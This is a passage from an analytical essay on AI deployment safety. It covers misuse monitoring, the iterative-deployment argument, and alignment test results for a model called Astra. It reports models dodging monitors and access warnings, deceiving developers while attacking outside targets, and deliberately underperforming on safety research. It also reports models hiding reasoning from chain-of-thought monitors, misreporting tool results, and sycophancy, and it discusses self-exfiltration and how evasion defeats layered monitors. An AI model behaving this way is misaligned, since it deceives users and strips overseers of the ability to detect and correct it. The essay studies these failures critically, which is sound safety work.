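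Even with full records, a company sees only what happens on its own service. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI investigates combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different parts of an operation. One company may see a harmless-looking translation while another sees the plan it belongs to. OpenAI wants AI companies to share information about abuse faster, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

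### The privacy objection

People tell chat apps about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Monitoring means a company checks these conversations for wrongdoing, although nearly all users have done nothing wrong. Some, such as a teenager with an embarrassing medical question, may stop asking for help they need. The records that make investigation possible can also leak, or a court or government can demand them. Anthropic's September report describes surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. A government that wanted such a system would also want to know what dissidents had told a chatbot.

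The companies' best reply is that software does most of the reading. In the example above, the second check would cut the number of innocent conversations investigators see from 1,000 in a million to about 10. Better detectors therefore protect privacy as well as safety. Anthropic has also used Clio, which finds patterns in large numbers of conversations, and hierarchical summarisation, which condenses conversations in stages, so investigators don't need to start by reading everything in full.

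Failing to monitor can also harm people's privacy. One espionage group in Anthropic's report took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The people in those records had no say in whether the group could use Claude, and stopping the group sooner might have protected them.

These replies justify checking messages as they arrive better than they justify storing them for a long time. A filter can work without a permanent archive, but a long investigation needs stored records, and the same archive would also hold the records of innocent people. OpenAI says it wants to preserve privacy "where appropriate" while still detecting misuse, which leaves most of the difficult choices open. A company could answer much of the objection by keeping records for a short, publicly stated period unless a specific suspicion justified keeping them longer. It could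 also publish how many conversations its staff read and how many of those turned out to be innocent.

### What monitoring has found

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This figure covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so it is a poor guide to how many dangerous people the company caught.

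A much smaller group gives a better idea of serious misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI to write malware or other attack tools.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (the unauthorised use of one model's output to train another). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse".

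The espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to find targets, run phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

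Anthropic says it disrupted all of this activity, but in these cases it cut off access only after the attackers had done serious damage. The bans did not recover the mailboxes, though they may have prevented further attacks or forced the groups to spend time finding another model.

Only one of the cases, which involved distillation, included Fable or Mythos-class models. This is encouraging, and Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models with greatly reducing their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 was available to the public for little more than two of the nine months. Attackers may not have had much time to use it, or Anthropic may not have found the ones who did.

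OpenAI has published misuse reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Their activities included scams, cyberattacks, covert influence operations and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people. OpenAI believed at the time that AI made the attackers' old methods faster without giving them new abilities.

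OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. The Russian one ran a fake research organisation in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

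The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create material for the campaign. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the organisation published was apparently original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI's monitoring therefore helped to expose a campaign that would have existed without ChatGPT. But the operators had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superior, so investigators can't assume that every achievement claimed in the reports is real.

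In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a separate, voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports on such behaviour from the previous six months. Because OpenAI chose what to publish, the number of reports does not indicate how often its models misbehave.

### Estimating what monitors miss

Published cases and counts of suspended accounts both leave out misuse that nobody detected. A year with few reported cases could therefore be the result of effective safeguards or of monitoring that missed the misuse.

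A company could compare independent sources of leads to estimate how many malicious operations it has missed. Suppose its own detectors find 80 operations in a year, outside tips lead it to 50, and 20 appear in both groups. The detectors then found 20 of the 50 operations in the tips, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all operations, there were about 200 in total. The company has found 110 of them and missed about 90.

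The estimate would probably be too low, because careless operators are easy for both the detectors and outsiders to find, which makes the two lists overlap more than they would by chance. The company could also plant realistic test cases among its records and count how many reach a human investigator, but it can only plant the kinds of misuse it has already thought of.

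## The argument that deployment leads to safe AGI, and whether lessons carry over

Staged release, safety frameworks, usage policies and monitoring can reduce the harm that today's models do. OpenAI goes further in its London job advertisement, calling responsible use of its products a key part of the path to safe AGI. This claim could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

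### Three readings of the claim

The most modest reading is that responsible deployment limits the damage before AGI is built. OpenAI sells models while it works towards AGI, and it should stop people from using them for fraud and blackmail. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether AGI itself will be safe, because a company could protect every ChatGPT customer and still build an AGI that nobody can control.

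A more ambitious reading is that deployment is a source of knowledge. The company sees what goes wrong with each model, works out why, and uses what it learns to make the next model safer. If enough of this knowledge applies to AGI, the company will know how to make AGI safe by the time it builds it. OpenAI mostly defends this reading in its essays on the subject.

Deployment may also give institutions practice. A company's staff learn to investigate alarms at any hour, outside testers learn what access to ask for, and officials learn which rules companies can get around. Some of this practice could be useful even if AGI works quite differently from today's models, because someone will still need the authority and the willingness to shut a system down. But institutions can also pick up bad habits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns that a habit of releasing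 models as soon as they are ready also affects other companies' decisions.

The London job, catching malicious users, helps to limit harm. It helps to make AGI safe only if OpenAI learns something from catching today's fraudsters that it will still need when it builds AGI.

### The argument in four premises

OpenAI set out its reasoning in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI wrote that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so it wanted to deploy less powerful versions of the technology and minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) added a view of how AI progresses. Together, the essays support the following argument:

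1. Progress is gradual enough for lessons from one system to hold for the next.
2. Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
3. Society adapts between steps, while mistakes are still affordable.
4. The company acts on what it learns, even at a cost.

Therefore, releasing successive models under safeguards is safer than building AGI in private.

OpenAI stated premise 1 most clearly in 2025. It said it used to expect a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a company could practise for that moment only by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. In such a world, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

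Both essays support premise 2. In 2023 OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without trying things out. In 2025 it wrote that safe AGI requires testing systems both in the laboratory and in the real world. In support of premise 3, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people time to experience the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low."

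Premise 4 appears mainly as a promise. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for example if deployment empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment." The 2025 essay lists alternatives such as testing a model in secure settings, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing technologies the AI develops instead of the AI itself. OpenAI has since used the first two with Astra. But neither essay explains how OpenAI would recognise that the balance had shifted, so outsiders can't easily check whether it is keeping the promise.

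Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The argument compares deployment only with building AGI in private, but companies could also build more slowly. Deployment may also speed up AI development. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly as a "starting gun" that drew money and attention into AI, and that this effect has little to do with whether progress is continuous. If he is right, deployment may weaken premise 1, since companies with more money can make larger jumps between models. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

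### What OpenAI's rivals say

Anthropic gives a different main reason for working on powerful models. Its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level, so researchers need access to such systems to study them. That is a reason to build leading models, but not necessarily to sell them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research. It began deploying Claude only when the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also hopes that a successful and careful company will push its competitors into a "race to the top" on safety.

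Google DeepMind comes closer to OpenAI's premise 1. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Researchers can then test their methods on each system and discover mistaken assumptions. This supports building AI in steps, but not necessarily releasing each one to the public. The paper also allows that AI might speed up AI research. Progress could then be gradual relative to the effort put into it but still very fast in calendar time. That would help researchers more than legislators, who need time to pass laws.

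Safe Superintelligence Inc. has pursued the opposite strategy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company with two others in June 2024. It has described itself as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with a safe superintelligence as its only product. It argued that this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure, and that it could advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

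Sutskever has since become less sure. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether the company still planned a straight shot, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", because people find powerful AI very hard to imagine until they see it. He added that even a straight-shot company would release its superintelligence gradually.

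Sutskever's change of mind supports premise 3 better than premise 1. He wants people to see powerful AI so that governments, the public and AI companies take it seriously. That could work even if nothing engineers learn from today's models applies to later ones.

Safe Superintelligence's conduct has changed less than Sutskever's opinions. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, when Safe Superintelligence still had no product. Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* found that the company had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper in more than two years. FutureSearch gave it a 3% chance of showing anything in 2026.

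Safe Superintelligence can read OpenAI's published system cards and incident reports, so the two companies should not be compared as if they were running separate experiments. A private laboratory may get by with little deployment of its own partly because its competitors deploy so much.

Patel argued to Sutskever that deployment generally makes technology safer. He couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. He said that aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

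This is a good argument, but it depends on premise 1. Investigators can learn from an aircraft crash because it leaves wreckage to examine and society survives it. The next aircraft is also similar enough for the same repair to work, and aircraft don't try to mislead investigators.

### Was GPT-2 an example of excessive caution?

OpenAI said in its 2025 essay that it first withheld the full GPT-2 model because it expected a sudden leap to AGI, a view it had since abandoned. It said this expectation had led it to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power."

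Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and rejects this account. According to Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), he argued that the company released GPT-2 step by step and shared lessons at each step, the same approach it now calls iterative deployment. He said none of this depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

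The reason OpenAI gave at the time supports Brundage. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* quotes the company's concern that people might use GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. That concern is about GPT-2 itself, and one can hold it whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually.

Brundage was more concerned with the burden of proof than with history. He thought the essay treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that the company would "otherwise, just keep shipping." He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. His worry is reasonable, because evidence of danger may arrive only after the harm. GPT-2 did little damage, but this doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, since a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never occurs.

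OpenAI has not consistently put the burden of proof on those who think a model is dangerous, as Brundage feared it would. In August 2026 it treated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, so the burden fell on those who thought the model was safe. However, it released Astra without resolving whether the model might hide misbehaviour.

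### Gradual progress and sudden failures

Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI's position, but in 2025 he agreed that, with proper precautions, making models available was on balance helpful. He thinks iterative deployment is a good strategy only if the company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop."

His main disagreement is about what he calls phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He suggests that GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research may all have been such points. He considers another especially important, which would come when an AI system no longer needs a person to check its work. For example, a bookkeeping agent that needs help with one invoice in a hundred still needs a bookkeeper nearby, while one that never needs help can work all night in 10,000 companies.

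Small improvements can also have sudden effects when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack on a computer system takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the attack in about 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in about 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 90%. The score on single steps would rise steadily from an already high level, while the share of successful attacks would go from almost none to most.

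This calculation is too simple, since models can retry a failed step and some mistakes don't matter. But it shows why an AI system's underlying abilities can improve continuously while the harm it can do increases suddenly. A company could avoid some surprises by testing the individual steps as well as the whole attack. It would then have to decide how cautious to be with a model that still fails almost every complete attempt.

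Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time, but that some new systems could differ greatly from their predecessors. OpenAI released models frequently in 2026, with Astra coming out only eight weeks after the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. But the changes weren't minor. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems.

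Mowshowitz also doubts that several safeguards will protect a company as well as they seem to. In its 2025 essay, OpenAI recommended layers of defence, so that an accident happens only if every layer fails. If four layers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. But if the skill that defeats one layer also defeats the others, nearly one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz expects highly capable models to have this kind of general skill at evasion. He still favours using several layers, but would count them as roughly one extra chance to catch a failure instead of four.

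### Failures that weaker models may never show

A bank can learn from a cashier who steals £20, because the till is short that evening. It can learn much less from a hundred cashiers who seem honest about what one of them would do if put in sole charge of both moving the money and keeping the books, because they have never had the chance to steal on a large scale and hide it.

A company that learns from weaker models faces a similar problem. A weak model that tries to deceive its users will probably do it badly, and the company will notice. Suppose the company then trains the model with a penalty for every deception that a monitor catches. The model may become more honest, or it may keep only the kinds of deception that the monitor misses. Test scores would improve either way, and the difference might become clear only in a later model with better reasons to deceive or more opportunities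 to get away with it.

Some failures may also be impossible to correct. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI could pause some of its training and repair its controls because it still controlled its own computers. It might not be able to recover if a model had copied itself to other machines and taken over the systems for shutting it down. Deploying weaker models first can reduce the number of things a company has to get right on its first attempt, but not to zero, because some model will be the first that can escape control in this way.

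Defenders of gradual deployment can reasonably reply that hiding misbehaviour is a skill, and that models will presumably be bad at it before they are good at it. Early attempts should be clumsy enough to catch, warning everyone before a model can succeed. The Hugging Face incident is arguably a warning of this kind, since people noticed it and OpenAI changed how it trains and monitors its models.

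If that prediction is right, companies need to recognise the warning signs and respond before a model becomes capable enough to stop showing them. GPT-6 Astra is the best recent test of whether they can do this.

### Astra's better behaviour

OpenAI had a recent lesson to apply to Astra, but it didn't come from customers' use of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident was mainly caused by a research model that had never been released outside the company. OpenAI used its two-week pause in training partly to strengthen its alignment training, which is meant to make a model respect the intentions of its users and developers.

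In most of the tests OpenAI published, Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Codex figures in the table come from a simulation in which both models continued real coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The figures for falsified data come from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a monitor that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
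| Tried to get around an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended harmful result in office software, under OpenAI's default rules for asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated Codex tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

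These results are evidence for premise 1. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, not in copies of the Hugging Face incident, yet Astra took none of the shortcuts that Sol had often tried in hacking exercises. If progress from Sol to Astra had made OpenAI's methods useless, we would expect Astra's results to be closer to Sol's, or worse.

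Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Transformer quotes him as finding it discouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate to about zero. He thinks this suggests that OpenAI is suppressing particular problems without changing the drives that cause them.

His explanation and OpenAI's both predict good scores on OpenAI's tests, but their predictions differ more for tests that someone else designs. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made honest contributions first to win their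 trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra had therefore learned to respect explicit limits fairly well, but was much less reliable when it had to infer them. That partly supports Greenblatt, but the published results include no comparable figure for Sol, so Astra may still have been an improvement. Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation, so it may be more careful with real systems. The Institute was cautious about this argument, because models from other companies had attacked after wrongly deciding that parts of a real environment were simulated.

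Astra's good scores are harder to interpret because the model often shows signs of recognising tests. In Apollo's tests at one high setting, 41% of cases included reasoning that it was probably being tested, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 51%. Apollo had only three days and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

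OpenAI tried to allow for this problem in the Codex simulation. When it left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. OpenAI also identified misbehaviour in this simulation by judging the models' written reasoning, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the fall from 73 cases to 34 may come from worse detection. The tests that record what a model does, such as whether it tries to get past a monitor, are less open to this objection.

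### Astra's less revealing reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI has relied on reading these steps to find out what a model is trying to do. In its 2025 essay, it called chain-of-thought models a new paradigm and said it wanted to learn from real-world use how to make them safe. One of the most useful lessons had been that a company can learn a lot by reading a model's reasoning, but eighteen months after the essay, Astra had made that lesson less dependable.

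OpenAI measured how well models could control what they wrote in their reasoning. In one case, it told them to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and floating dust, then gave the right answer. Sol and GPT-5.5 talked about the question. In medium-length passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

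Whether this change was sudden depends on the measure. Sol failed most of these tests and the next release, Astra, passed most of them, which looks like a jump. But the odds of passing (successes divided by failures) rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. By that measure, Astra continued an existing trend, which OpenAI could have anticipated from Sol's results. Three models are too few to establish a trend with much confidence, but they illustrate how a steady change can remove a safeguard quickly, which is close to what Mowshowitz predicted.

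A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily hide things habitually. In tests where nobody asked it to hide anything, Astra's reasoning was less informative mainly because it was shorter and sometimes nearly empty. Most of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared long passages of the same length. Astra also needs to write down fewer steps, which leaves a monitor with less to read. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve, without writing any reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour.

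Monitors can still check a model's actions. OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage simulated company systems while doing ordinary programming work. A monitor designed for this test almost always detected the sabotage when it could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning. OpenAI's actual monitoring system did less well, and sometimes didn't give an attempt a high enough priority to alert the security team. Monitors that could see only actions and answers generally did better on Astra than on Sol, though in one case this was because Astra was worse at hiding stolen figures in a document.

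Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from a model's actions than something like deleting a database, because a model that does mediocre safety research on purpose looks much like one that finds the research difficult. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said in September that he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. The AI Security Institute had found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in its own tests. In November, however, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Astra does underperform on safety research tasks. Poor performance doesn't prove intent, but a company would find it hard to learn about deliberate underperformance from deployment, because a disappointed user has no reason to report it as deception.

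OpenAI does not know exactly why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. It found that the control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful work, and is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish the content of the reasoning to any significant degree. Without knowing the cause, OpenAI can't easily predict whether the next model will be worse. Astra supports the warning in OpenAI's 2025 essay that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

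Premise 1 therefore looks reasonably strong for failures that a company can see and reward a model for avoiding, such as ignoring an explicit refusal. It is much weaker for failures that a more capable model can conceal, including the most dangerous ones. OpenAI's experience with Astra doesn't show that Astra has hidden aims, since most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. But OpenAI is less able to detect hidden aims in Astra than it was in Sol.

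### When to stop

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase. Astra shows that this ratio is hard to calculate. The model behaves better in most tests, but it is more dangerous if a hacker uses it and harder to monitor, and there is no agreed way to combine these changes into one measure.

OpenAI argued that Astra's good behaviour justified the release despite the loss of monitoring, which the company treats as a backstop. But monitoring is also one way OpenAI checks that alignment has worked. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, said the ability to monitor reasoning has "no good substitute now."

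OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at Astra's launch that the company would hold off on further scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, until it regained enough confidence. Mowshowitz wanted this kind of stopping rule from iterative deployment. But Transformer objects that it is unclear what the level is, if Astra hasn't already reached it. A published limit, with a test that outsiders could repeat, would be much more convincing.

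The time to set one may be short. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they might not. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such an agreement would let companies control the size of the steps instead of hoping that progress stays gradual. They would first need a way to measure a step, and a general intelligence score would not have shown what happened to Astra's reasoning.

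## Whether real use reveals what tests before release miss

OpenAI's second premise was that real use reveals failures that tests miss. Several recent cases support it, but "real use" includes both fifty employees trying out a model under close monitoring and the hundreds of millions of people who open ChatGPT each week. A company can learn from its employees' use without releasing the model to anyone else, so the premise could be true and still give little support to selling each new model to the public.

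### Why tests fall short

Testers look mainly for problems they have thought of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, that a set of tests may not cover all the uses that could make a new model misbehave. For example, a model that flatters users can pass if no test checks for flattery.

Test prompts also differ from ordinary ones because testers often write or select prompts that are likely to make a model fail. These prompts help show how bad a failure can get, but not how often failures will happen in ordinary use.

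Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had a detector based on GPT-5.2 judge whether records of GPT-5.2's work came from tests or from real use. The detector labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of test, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

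In tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be checking its work in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 generally behaved more safely when it suspected a test, according to the financial site Upstox. Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems, partly because it could also observe the model in pilot deployments. It was less confident about one set of tests that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations. Anthropic declined to publish the full results of those tests because the model had so often remarked that the situations looked like tests, according to a passage of the system card that Willison quotes.

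### Forecasting failures from past conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to get around all these problems by testing new models on real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
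3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, grade its real conversations with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts and scoring rules in advance. They improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the real rates.

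The forecasts were good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), while a standard OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had caused trouble before got 7 right (54%). With smaller changes included, simulation got 20 of 27 cases right and the standard test got 16.

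Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others. A forecaster who knew only which kinds were usually common would probably also get a high correlation.

A forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat, and for GPT-5.4, simulation did not beat it overall. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but some of its misses were large. It did better on the behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast on 8 of 11. A company is likely to care most about those behaviours, though it can't know beforehand which they will be.

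The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation clearly indicated that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, but gave no indication that it would also encourage emotional reliance more than twice as often.

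The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched. Suppose a user asks how much a year's rent costs in a particular city. The model might use the browser to multiply two numbers and present the answer as the result of a search. The arithmetic would be right, but the user would think the model had checked a source.

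Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during these releases. They detected it when they later used their method to simulate GPT-5.1's release. But for GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was about 21 times higher. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated setup and the real ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the likely cause. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

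#### One product line

The forecasts cover only part of one product line. They exclude the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, as well as temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a model will behave inside a bank's software or while it edits a company's code.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. An unreleased model tested on live systems could cause the damage that the test was supposed to predict. A separate experiment on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff therefore used another model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. The imitator had a copy of the code, records of past tool use and other help. An automatic judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as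 it would have by guessing. The simulation therefore looked realistic to that judge, but it is less clear how well it can forecast the behaviour of a new agent.

#### What the study implies about release

The main study relied on conversations that OpenAI could collect only by releasing earlier models. But once a company has such conversations, it can find many of the next model's failures before any customer encounters them. The study is therefore better evidence that past data can replace some of the learning from wide release than that each new model needs its own wide release.

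Forecasts can also use older, public data. The exercise was repeated with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their transcripts. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They were much weaker at predicting which of two models would behave better, and were right only 64% of the time.

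Old conversations are least useful when the product is new. A collection of chats from 2025 can't show what a personal agent will do with thousands of connected apps, and the authors warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what models can do. To find out, a company launching such an agent needs people to use it, although it could start with a small group.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

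On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

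OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, although they did not call the problem sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers' impressions and later said this was a mistake.

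The A/B test is a problem for premise 2 because it measured real use and its results were misleading. OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model, and a flattering model can do well on all three. In a passage Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A larger A/B test with the same measurements would probably have produced the same misleading result, with greater statistical confidence.

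Wide release did expose the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on the newer version's advice.

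OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These sensible reforms are all ways to catch similar problems before a model reaches the public.

One lesson did depend on having many users. OpenAI realised that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier, and a laboratory test can't reveal that kind of change in the public's habits. But OpenAI could have learned this without the faulty update, by studying how people used the version they already had.

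### A long-running model inside OpenAI

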